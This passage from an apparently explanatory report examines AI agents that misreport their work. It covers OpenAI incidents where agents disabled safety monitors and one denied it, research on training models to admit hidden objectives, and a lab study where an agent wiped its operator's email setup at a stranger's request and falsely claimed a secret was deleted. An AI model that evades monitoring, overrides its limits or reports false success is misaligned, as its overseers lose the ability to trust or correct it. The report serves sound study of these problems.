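The same thing could happen with the customer list from the first section. The operator asks the main agent to delete every copy of `customers.csv`. The main agent tells a subagent to delete copies "where appropriate", and the subagent leaves the backup because backups seem worth keeping. The subagent truthfully reports that it has deleted the appropriate copies, and the main agent shortens this to "all copies deleted". The operator gets a false report, though neither agent meant to mislead anyone. To trace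 the error, a reviewer needs the messages between the agents as well as the record of each agent's actions.

Astra's denial was not this kind of accident, because Astra did not depend on a subagent's summary to know what had happened. It had received the original prohibition and approved the removal itself.

Information can also get lost between a subagent and the human its parent agent reports to. In the Slack case, the subagent agreed at first that the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts, and it warned against silencing them. The parent agent overruled it, and the subagent complied. The researcher heard nothing about the disagreement, though a line such as "my subagent advised against this" would have been more informative than the rest of the report. Smyth and colleagues found that agents were less candid about gaps when they used subagents, which is consistent with this case,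 although their test did not involve overruled objections.

*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI found that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes. If an agent later relies on such notes to report its work, the report can be wrong from the start.

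### Overzealous or evasive

OpenAI is considering two explanations for the October cases. The first, which it calls "benign overpersistence," is that the agents kept pursuing their tasks, interpreted their instructions too broadly, and did not understand why monitoring mattered. The second is that the agents tend to evade monitoring in particular and used the instructions as an excuse. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company wrote.

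Considerable evidence supports the benign explanation. Both agents were doing routine engineering, and each had an instruction that it could misread. According to OpenAI, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards. The June case also points this way, although OpenAI did not offer it as evidence on this question. No monitor blocked that model, but it too met a restriction, found reasons to bypass it and finished the job. A general tendency to find reasons to bypass obstacles would explain all three cases without assuming that the models target monitors in particular.

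But Sol's agent had reached the right answer before abandoning it, and Astra had an explicit prohibition, which is hard to misread. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Overzealous instruction-following does not explain Astra's denial, because nobody had told it to give a reassuring answer.

The denial does not prove that Astra was trying to escape monitoring, either. An agent that had learned to make its work look successful, as the late version of o3 apparently had in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, might deny dropping a required component whether or not it was a monitor. To help settle the matter, researchers could compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other components that interfere with their work just as much.

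OpenAI plans paired evaluations, which could make that comparison if the two versions of a task differ only in whether the obstacle is a monitor. It also plans to restart runs from the same point to see how agents continue. If Astra denied the removal in 2 of 100 continuations, its October answer would look like a rare slip, while 90 of 100 would suggest a consistent tendency. OpenAI will also examine the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, which may reveal considerations missing from its written reasoning. It also wants to test for motivated reasoning, in which a model starts from a preferred conclusion and looks for arguments to support it.

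If the agents misunderstood, clearer instructions and better training on the purpose of monitoring should help prevent a recurrence. If they were looking for an excuse, a more detailed rule may only give them more wording to argue with. OpenAI's immediate fixes don't depend on which explanation is right or on what an agent reports. It has updated Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that it requires for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

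### OpenAI as the only witness

Williams describes Astra as removing monitoring from the user's code, which probably means that the monitor covered the software under construction. Headlines such as The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) suggest more broadly that the agents had escaped observation altogether. OpenAI still had enough records to establish that both agents had considered keeping the safeguards. However, neither run stopped automatically, and neither incident received the top severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team.

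These cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI warned that its incident reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of frequency, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In September, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That average improvement is compatible with the false answer in October.

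Nearly everything the public knows about the three incidents comes from OpenAI, which trained the models, ran the agents, investigated them and decided what to publish. Outsiders are therefore in much the same position as the researcher who read that no messages had been sent. CNA also notes that OpenAI acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties had made them public.

The June case is a partial exception, because Sepolia's public ledger recorded the payment independently of OpenAI. But the company's report redacts the wallet address and the amount, according to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, so outsiders cannot easily find the payment on the ledger. Nobody has identified the wallet's owner, who might not recognize the account from the report.

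## Training a model to admit what it did

Astra gave a false answer when a user asked about the monitor. Developers can try to train that tendency out of a model. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested a simple method, self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained a model to admit to wrong answers in a quiz, then checked whether it would also admit to a secret objective.

### A quiz with deliberate mistakes

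Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. The training data contains two short conversations for each question, 770 in total. In one, the model gives the right answer, and in the other, the wrong one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully.

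One question is about the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. In one conversation, the model correctly answers "necrosis" and then confirms that it was telling the truth. In the other, it answers "apoptosis", the body's orderly disposal of its own cells, and then admits that it was not telling the truth. The data doesn't mention secret objectives, tools or agents.

The training covers both turns, so the model learns to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. The method hardly works without training on the first turn. When Li and colleagues trained only the second turn, using ready-made wrong answers, later questioning recovered no details of any hidden objective. GPT-4.1 already judged ready-made answers correctly about 98% of the time, so it had little to learn from them. Training it only to give wrong answers lowered that figure to about 73%, where guessing would score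 50%. Training on the first turn therefore seems to create some of the dishonesty that training on the second turn corrects.

The admissions also have to match what the model believes. Li and colleagues built another training set from very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to disown these confident errors did little to make it more honest elsewhere. Training it to stand by them, and to disown correct answers it did not believe, restored much of the effect. The method therefore teaches a model to report its beliefs, so it cannot help when those beliefs are wrong. For example, an agent that never found the backup of `customers.csv` would still report in good faith that the customer list was gone.

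### Questioning a model with something to hide

For the test, GPT-4.1 worked through four tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In half of the runs, its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, the model organised a day trip while secretly sharing someone's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for conference visitors and secretly favoured American Airlines, even when those flights cost much more. In the other two, it played a tutor and tried to obtain the user's email address or slip in a suspicious link.

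Each task had 20 runs with a hidden objective and 20 without. After each run, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it had none. They repeated the question ten times.

An admission counts as a true positive (TP) if the model had a hidden objective and a false positive (FP) if it had none. A denial by a model that had one is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of admissions that are true, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of trials with a hidden objective in which the model admits it, TP / (TP + FN). The F1 score combines the two:

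F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high. With one wording of the question, the trained model admitted a hidden objective in 779 of the 800 trials where it had one and in 43 of the 800 where it had none. Its recall was 97%, its precision was 95% (779/822), and its F1 was 0.96. The untrained model made ten true admissions and one false one, so its precision was almost as good (10/11), but its F1 was only 0.02 because it denied having a hidden objective in nearly every trial.

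With the wording Li and colleagues use for their main result, F1 rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after. They report a false positive rate of 0–1%, but the 43 false admissions above amount to a rate of 5.4%. All 43 occurred in the two tutoring tasks. The lower rate may apply only to the main wording.

The difference between false positive rates of 1% and 5.4% would matter a great deal to an auditor, because far fewer than half of all agents are likely to have a hidden objective. If 100 out of 10,000 agents do, questioning with a recall of 97% would find 97 of them. A false positive rate of 1% would add 99 false admissions, so about half of all admissions would be true. A rate of 5.4% would add more than 500, so only about 15% of admissions would be true.

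Li and colleagues also tested whether the model would reveal its objective. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten repetitions. After training, questioning recovered every detail for the day trip, 55% each for the flights and the email address, and 28% for the link. Questioning the untrained model recovered none.

The most effective order of questions was the forced choice, then a request to complete the sentence "My secret objective is", then a request for more detail. Starting with an open-ended question led to more denials and refusals. In some flight-booking runs, when the researchers asked whether the objective had other details, the trained model replied, "Yes, my last reply was accurate." That is a stock phrase from the quiz, so the model had partly learned to repeat set wording. But it usually denied having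 an objective when it had none, so it had not just learned to confess every time.

### What the model admitted to

The trained model reported what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had done it. It achieved its hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and an admission counted as correct even when it had failed. Suppose someone secretly adds an order to the deletion agent's instructions, telling it to keep a copy of `customers.csv`. After this training, the agent might well admit to the order, but the operator would still have to check whether the copy exists. The training also didn't improve the model's behavior, since it completed its hidden objectives about as often as before.

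The misconduct at OpenAI was different because Astra had no secret orders to remove the monitor and broke an explicit instruction by removing it. A model that has learned to reveal secret orders may or may not also reveal that it disobeyed an explicit instruction.

Because the objectives were in the system prompt, anyone who could read the prompt could have found them without asking the model. The people who can fine-tune a model can usually read its prompt. A customer or website owner who cannot read the prompt has no say in the model's training. Asking may still be quicker than searching a long record, especially if the instruction reached the agent through a web page or another agent's message. Li and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4.1 read each run without the system prompt, and it missed nearly every hidden objective, but they had chosen objectives that such a monitor would find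 hard to spot.

The model was also instructed to keep its objectives secret, so a model that follows its system prompt less faithfully will reveal more without being any more honest. In a separate test with conflicting instructions, the training reduced GPT-4.1's compliance with the system prompt from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues accept that this drop probably contributed to the admissions but doubt that it explains them all. Training on wrong answers alone cut compliance to 29%, and it would be useful to check whether that version also reveals its objectives.

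Questions about harm worked less well, and two wordings had F1 scores of 0.32 and 0.55. Overspending on flights is not obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe. An investigator who asks an agent whether it did anything dangerous may therefore get a "no" from an agent that would have answered a more neutral question truthfully.

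GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is several generations older than Astra. It also disclosed unusually little before the training. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details in the same tasks with no special training, so the jump from 0 to 0.98 may be due as much to GPT-4.1 as to the method.

### Goals acquired in training

A goal that a model learns in training is not written in any prompt, so neither the operator nor the model can look it up. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested similar training on Claude models in five settings, one of which involved such a goal. The training examples included a car-repair assistant that was told to play down brake faults but confessed when a customer asked about them. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers added prompts that encouraged honesty.

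They made the least progress on the model with the trained-in goal. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in automatic graders, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. After honesty training, it answered honestly 36% of the time, compared with 10% with prompting alone. When researchers asked four times with an honesty prompt and counted any honest answer as a success, the result was about as good as a single attempt after the best training. Repeated asking takes fewer resources, but it helps only if someone can tell which answer is honest.

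Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known habit, and then trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes a variant describe its own habit. On a rebuilt version of the grader-exploiting model, the adapter raised the number of biases the model admitted from 2 to 16 out of 52. The model never admitted that it was trying to please the grader, which was the aim behind all the biases, so an auditor would have learned about some of the biases but not their common cause.

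The adapter also produced false admissions. Deliberate underperformance was mentioned in 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, but also in 15.8% of answers from models that did not deliberately underperform. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter tends to produce reports of habits from its own training data when a model has none of them. Its reports are therefore better for suggesting where an auditor should look than for establishing what a model does.

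A more basic problem is that models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, as Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?*. If the grader-exploiting model does not know its own goal, its denial is an error, and training it to be honest cannot correct that. Wang and colleagues are unsure what the highest achievable score would be for this model, so their 36% could be poor or close to the best possible. There is therefore some evidence that honesty training carries over to goals acquired in training, but much less evidence than there is for goals written in a prompt.

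### What a model can know about itself

Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outsider with the same data about its behaviour lacks. If models have no such access, training them to report on themselves can make them report more readily, but investigators could learn nothing from those reports that they couldn't learn by reading the records carefully.

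A model that is willing to disclose can mostly answer questions about instructions and actions from the record and the system prompt, even when another model did the work. In one experiment, Li and colleagues questioned the trained model about runs that the untrained GPT-4.1 had carried out. The main F1 score fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, although the share of details recovered in the flight task dropped from 55% to 15%.

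Privileged access matters more for questions that the record cannot settle, such as whether OpenAI's research model decided to hide whose test funds it had spent. The evidence that models have such access is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on the same behaviour. In another experiment, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

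Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models can tell what caused their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. Training models on the results of many such experiments made them much better at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect their own answers. The researchers call this self-explanation, but they do not imply that it relies on privileged access.

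The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even privileged access would not amount to introspection, because one internal state can vary with another without being about it. For example, an agent might write more hesitantly after skipping files, but the hesitation would not be a report that it had skipped them.

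Blandfort and Pawar found that an outside model with the record predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did, which supports the same conclusion. For now, an agent's explanation of its own motives deserves no more weight than an outsider's reading of the same transcript. Its account of its actions can be more useful, mainly because someone can check it.

### The cost in wrong answers

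On new questions like those in the quiz, the model trained to make mistakes gave false answers 39% of the time, compared with about 1% for the original GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on three harder benchmarks when they prompted the model to reason step by step, but few operators would want an agent that gets so many simple questions wrong.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove this side effect in a 2026 follow-up. The original method uses wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would not normally give, which pushes the model towards new errors. The follow-up compared this with training on the model's own mistakes. The researchers collected these by asking GPT-4.1 each question ten times and keeping the questions it got right 40–80% of the time.

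They then tested each version on questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The untrained model got 9% of them wrong this time, and the version trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong. The version trained on answers it would never have given got 48% wrong, close to the 43% for Li and colleagues' original model. The side effect therefore comes from training on answers the model did not itself produce, and is largely avoided by using its own mistakes instead.

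Training on the model's own mistakes also removed most of the benefit. In one test, the researchers told each model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The version trained on foreign errors disowned wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model. In the tutoring tasks, only training on foreign errors reliably led the model to reveal its objective under open questioning.

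One possible explanation is that a model believes its own mistakes, so admitting them means saying something it takes to be false. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding about beliefs. But Chaurasia and colleagues found that training on mistakes GPT-4.1 made in about 13% of its attempts worked about as badly as training on mistakes it made in about 65%. They describe the project as a negative result. They tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run for each version, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

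Developers could instead apply the honesty training only to a copy of the model. The original would do the work, and the trained copy would answer questions about it, as in the experiment where the trained model answered questions about GPT-4.1's runs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) creates a similar separation by putting the honest behaviour in an adapter that stays off while the model works. In both designs, the admission is closer to an audit than a confession, because it comes from a different version of the model than the one that did the work.

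### More honest or more thorough

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher and a co-author of Wang and colleagues' study, sees two ways such training might succeed. It could correct dishonest behaviour directly, or it could give the model a separate output channel that training never rewards for dishonesty.

Marks thinks the first approach works and carries over to new situations, but only if the training covers cases where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice teaches it nothing about honesty if it already says so. Li and colleagues found that training only the second turn failed, which supports him, since GPT-4.1 was already truthful there. The follow-up supports him in part. Honest mistakes aren't dishonesty, so his condition predicts that training on them will do little, but it doesn't explain as easily why training on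 mistakes that the model made only occasionally, and may have known to be wrong, worked no better.

He finds less evidence for the second approach. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer honestly in a specially marked section, but the models still sometimes lied there, and the section worked no better than general honesty training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a variant in which the model writes a confession after its main answer, and training scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting that it broke an instruction raises the confession's score and does not count against the model.

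OpenAI's models already confessed fairly well before this training and somewhat more fully after it, so Marks suspects that it made their confessions more thorough rather than more honest. Researchers at OpenAI told him that they had found no deliberate omissions in the earlier confessions either, which fits his view. They also pointed to an experiment in which a model learned to trick a weak grader and still learned to confess to doing so. Marks doubts that the model would have become less candid without confession training, and the researchers had not run the experiment without it.

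More thorough reports would be valuable to operators, because a thorough agent would have listed many of the gaps that went unreported in OverclaimBench. But thoroughness offers little protection when an agent has learned to conceal something, perhaps because its training rewarded appearing to succeed.

Self-report fine-tuning also depends on someone asking the right question. The researcher who read that no Slack messages had been sent had no obvious reason to ask about safety alerts. In 2026, *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* described agents that learned to call a reporting tool when they misbehaved. After this training, fewer of their harmful actions went unnoticed.

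## Agents with email accounts in a live laboratory, and who answers for them

Outsiders can check a February 2026 university study more easily than the OpenAI incidents, because the researchers published chat logs and session transcripts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent wiped its own email set-up to get rid of a secret, then wrongly reported that the secret was gone. Several people and organisations contributed to that failure, so it is a good test case for deciding who should answer when an agent does damage and misreports it.

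### Six agents and twenty testers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools, a scheduler and files that serve as long-term memory. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), an email account and access to a Discord chat server, where it talked to its operator, other people and sometimes other agents. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite any file there, including their own operating instructions.

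The agents were less independent than this suggests. People prompted most of their actions, scheduled jobs often failed early on, and Ash needed a lot of human help just to get its email working.

The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which agents are not meant to serve several users at once and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels like Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call their system "homebrewed". They opened it up on purpose because agents in public use will meet strangers, some of them hostile.

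The study is a collection of cases. As in security testing, one successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. The study cannot show how often the weakness leads to trouble, because the researchers did not record every failed attempt. For instance, several researchers tried to impersonate an operator before one succeeded. Shapira's project website, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour, but these counts do not amount to a failure rate of ten in sixteen.

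OverclaimBench could report rates because it counted every run, but it could detect only the kind of failure its designers were looking for. In the email case, the researchers were testing whether Ash would reveal a secret to its operator, and they discovered the false report of a deletion in the process.

### The secret that stayed in the mailbox

Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash's operator was another researcher, Chris Wendler. Ash agreed to Shapira's request, but then let slip on Discord that there was a secret. It posted in a channel that others could read that it would reply "silently via email only". Shapira then asked it to delete the email.

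Ash had no tool for deleting email because nobody had finished setting one up. It suggested partial workarounds, but Shapira kept pressing. Eventually it found that it could reset its whole email installation, which it called a "nuclear" solution. Shapira approved, Ash asked again, and she approved again. Ash ran the reset, lost access to its mail and claimed the secret was gone.

Wendler found the message still in the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider. Ash had removed only the email software on its own machine, while the messages were stored on Proton's servers. Wendler commented, "You broke my toy," and had to reinstall the software by hand.

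Ash's report was partly true, since the reset had gone through. But Shapira had asked Ash to delete an email, and a local reset does not show that the email was gone. The report therefore seems unfaithful in Xu and colleagues' sense. Ash could easily have reported that the email software was gone but the message might still be on Proton's servers.

A reviewer who read the transcript without knowing how Proton stores mail might well have accepted the claim. Checking the mailbox showed that it was false. If the password had been real, the false assurance could have done more harm than the loss of the software, because Shapira would have had less reason to change the password. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could simply have suggested a new password.

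Human accounts of the incident have been imprecise too. The preprint by Shapira and colleagues refers to the wiping of "the email server", which their later version corrects to the local email installation. The difference matters because wiping the server that stored the message would have made Ash's claim true. The earlier wording has already spread to *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a paper on the law of agency by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, which cites the case as one in which an agent reset "an entire mail server".

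### An accusation by another agent

The next day, Wendler asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It wrote that "Nuclear options work" and presented the episode as confirmation that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". But the nuclear option had not removed the email, and Ash had carried out a destructive request from someone with no authority over it.

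A day later, acquaintances outside the lab told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests". The listed charge was that Ash had "accessed and deleted confidential information (Natalie's password) without authorization, which constitutes credential theft".

Almost every part of the accusation is wrong. The password was still in the mailbox. Shapira herself had given it to Ash, so nobody had stolen it and Ash did not need to break into anything to see it. She had also asked for the deletion and confirmed it twice. Ash did disable the email set-up without its operator's permission, but the accusation leaves that out.

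The accuser probably relied on Ash's own post, since the entry appeared a day later and repeats the false claim of a deletion. If so, Ash's unchecked report led directly to a second false claim, this one against Ash. Shapira and colleagues warn more generally that when an agent misreports the results of its actions, later decisions by people or software may depend on that false record.

The list slightly resembles the forum in Bovens's definition of accountability, because it publicly judges conduct. But as far as the study records, the accuser did not question Ash or Wendler, and it had no access to the mailbox. Fortune (2026) reported that a security researcher had found a way to pose as any agent on Moltbook, so the accuser's identity is also uncertain. The accusation has since disappeared, and Ash created and removed several versions of its own post, so an outsider comparing the two has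 to rely largely on images the researchers saved.

### Other reports that went wrong

Ash made a similar mistake in another case. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them used this to test whether guilt would push Ash into bigger and bigger concessions. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone". But the names were still in the running conversation, which the model could read. A second researcher caught the contradiction when Ash acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the first one.

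Ash then explained the difference between stored memory and the current conversation. Shapira and colleagues judge the explanation accurate, though it looked evasive by that point, and they consider each of Ash's statements defensible on its own. A person who wanted the names removed would still have been misled.

In another test, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and trouble shutting the programs down later, but it left the two existing programs running. A short chat with someone other than the operator had put permanent processes on the operator's machine.

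A follow-up question sometimes improved an agent's report. Jarvis first listed six emails from a twelve-hour period and, when the person asked it to check, returned all 18 and explained the discrepancy. It did better than OpenAI's Astra, which answered a direct question falsely. But the person asking Jarvis was an outsider with no right to see any of the emails, which contained bank details and a social security number.

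Quinn's reports were incomplete because of Moonshot's service, not the agent itself. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, the service cut off the answer with "An unknown error occurred". It did the same when asked about research on censorship in language models. Neither Quinn nor the researcher received an explanation. An operator who saw only the error message could easily have taken it for a technical fault.

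After Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing their file systems, Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to refuse such requests from the researcher in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether Mira would have followed it in a later session. One remedy people expect from an accountable party is a promise not to repeat the mistake, but an agent can make that promise without any means of keeping it.

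### Dividing the blame for the lost email

Shapira and colleagues list those who might be at fault in the deleted-secret case: the person who made the request, the agent, the operator who set no access controls, the makers of the framework and the company that trained the model. They do not choose among them, and argue that the answer depends on whether one asks how people assign blame, how they should assign it, or how a court would rule. They conclude that under current designs responsibility cannot be clearly attributed or enforced. At a minimum, they want those who build and deploy agents to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

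That conclusion may be too pessimistic for this case, because different people could have prevented each of the harms. Wendler lost his agent's email set-up, Shapira received a false assurance, and readers of Moltbook got a misleading story.

Suppose Shapira had been a stranger rather than a colleague running a test. She asked for the deletion, kept pressing, and twice confirmed a step that Ash had presented as drastic. That counts against her, but how much depends on what Ash told her. If it warned her that its operator would lose his email connection, she knowingly approved damage to someone else's property. If it only offered to reset its own account, she could reasonably have assumed that the decision was Ash's to make. She was also the victim of the false assurance.

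Wendler suffered the first harm and also helped to cause it. He exposed the agent, Ash, to people who were free to attack it, while Ash had unrestricted command access and no ordinary way to delete a message. He could also overrule Ash when he was paying attention. In the guilt experiment, Ash spent over an hour promising to leave the server, but one message from Wendler made it stay. He is most clearly responsible for the Moltbook post, because he asked for it and could have checked the mailbox before Ash published anything.

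The model's developer, Moonshot, was better placed than anyone to prevent the false assurance. An operator can restrict what an agent does to its email, but only further training is likely to change how readily the model reports success. Still, one false report does not prove that a model has a defect. A claim against Moonshot would be much stronger with a measured rate of false reports, preferably alongside rates for comparable models, and a case study cannot provide one.

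According to the later version of the study, the researchers themselves gave the agent unrestricted shell access, meaning the power to run any command, contrary to the default settings. The case against OpenClaw's makers is therefore weaker than it appears from the study's question, in which the makers are said to have granted that access. The makers would have less of a defence if somebody had installed OpenClaw on a personal computer, where an agent can by default reach all the local files and credentials, or if they knew that most users ignored their advice.

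On these facts, the operator seems most responsible for the lost email set-up and the misleading post, and the developer for the false assurance. A court might well disagree, particularly if the chat showed that the requester knew what the reset would do.

### What the law expects of a human agent

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and talent agents. In American law, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on his or her behalf, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent's actions. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists the duties this relationship creates. Cheong and colleagues examine four of them. Loyalty, the duty to put the principal's interests first, matters least here.

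The duty of disclosure in section 8.11 requires an agent to volunteer facts that the principal would want, if the agent knows them or has reason to know them. An employee who silenced safety alerts and reported only that no messages had gone out would probably breach this duty, even though the report was true.

The duty of care in section 8.08 requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. Good intentions are no defence, because the test compares the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable agent.

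The duty of obedience, in sections 8.09 and 2.02, requires an agent to stay within its authority, reasonably interpreted, and to follow lawful instructions. An agent who refuses an instruction has to inform the principal.

A human assistant who had done what Ash did would probably have broken all three duties. He would have had to tell Wendler, before acting, that an outsider was asking him to wipe the email software. Destroying an email connection that had been hard to set up in order to remove one message falls well below ordinary competence. Permission to manage a mail account does not normally include permission to disable it at a stranger's request.

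The false assurance is different because an agent owes the duty of disclosure to its principal, and Shapira was a third party. If a human assistant had given the assurance, her claim would have been for misrepresentation, for which agents are personally liable to outsiders. An operator's right to an honest account therefore has a different legal basis than the right of anyone else who deals with the agent.

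### Whether an AI agent can meet these duties

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot meet these duties, and that they fail at disclosure because they have poor access to their own states. Models give unreliable accounts of their reasoning and express more confidence than their accuracy justifies. They also confuse what they have deleted with what they still hold, as in the case of the researchers' names. They cannot reliably tell a principal what a job will cost, either. The amount of text a model processes determines the price, and in one experiment the paper cites, that amount varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task.

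This is convincing for motives and costs, but less so for actions, which an agent can usually look up in its own record. Cheong and colleagues write that Ash did not understand the difference between stored memory and the current conversation. But Ash later explained that difference accurately, so it may instead have given an assurance without checking. That is still a serious fault, but a developer might correct it with training or by requiring a check before any claim of deletion. A human agent could not plead ignorance either, since the duty covers facts the agent had reason to know.

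The paper's argument about care concerns institutions as much as models. Over decades, licensing exams, malpractice rulings, professional codes and insurers have settled what a competent lawyer does. AI agents have benchmarks, which rank models but do not establish what conduct is acceptable. Agents are also inconsistent. The paper cites an evaluation of 14 leading agents in which reliability did not improve as much as accuracy over 18 months. But a court could deal with Ash without a complete professional code, starting from a narrow rule such as that nobody should report that an item was deleted without checking the place where it was stored.

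To obey the right person, an agent must know whose instructions count. In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's operator. In the channel where it had already talked with the researcher, Ash compared the permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory files, change its own name and hand over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the operator's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that have no such ID. More generally, a language model receives instructions and all other text in the same stream, so it cannot reliably tell its principal's orders from those in a stranger's email.

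The second part of the argument would hold even if AI agents were perfectly capable. Agency law relies on human agents' self-interest to enforce their duties, and an AI agent has no assets or career to protect. A judgment against Ash would not have restored Wendler's email, and there is no reason to think it would have made the next report more careful. The "arrests" list is no substitute, since a bad reputation among other agents only matters to an agent that can benefit from a good one.

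### Liability for people and firms

The law can still hold the people and firms behind the agent responsible, and unlike the agent, they have something to lose. Shapira and colleagues mention two legal routes. Under product liability, a company pays for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court can make a company give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. Both suit a business like Moonshot better than a university lab or volunteers who contribute to a free framework.

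Another candidate is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. In a 1968 case, a drunken seaman flooded a dry dock by turning some valves, and the court held his employer liable because such conduct was a foreseeable risk. In another case, a truck driver caused an accident while on a personal phone call, and the employer was not liable.

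Cheong and colleagues think this test fits AI agents badly, because it separates work from private purposes and an AI agent has no private life. The test is hard to apply to Ash, which was serving neither Wendler nor itself when it ran the reset. Cheong and colleagues would still keep the idea behind the rule and place liability on whoever is best able to manage the risk.

Legislators can assign responsibility in advance by giving each party its own duties, as America's Investment Advisers Act of 1940 did for financial advice and the EU AI Act does for the providers, deployers and distributors of AI systems. They can also make it easier for claimants to win a case after harm has occurred. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, and other rules shift the burden of proof to a defendant who controls the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) combines strict liability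 for defects with presumptions in favour of claimants who lack information.

A variation on the deleted secret shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose the password was real, Shapira didn't change it because she relied on Ash's assurance, and a thief later found it in the mailbox. To recover her losses from Moonshot under ordinary rules, she would have to prove which decision in training or testing had led to the false report, using records that only Moonshot holds. With a presumption in her favour, Moonshot would have to produce those records or risk losing the case.

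Such rules risk holding parties liable for things they had little control over. Moonshot had no say in how the lab configured its agents, and it would be unfair to make it pay for the wiped software just because it could afford to. Cheong and colleagues accept that liability for everyone in the chain would go too far. Their most immediate proposal is more modest. They want companies that sell agents to state plainly that the product is not a fiduciary, meaning that it has no legal duty to put the user's interests first. That would correct users' expectations, but it would not compensate anyone.

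### The records a claim would need

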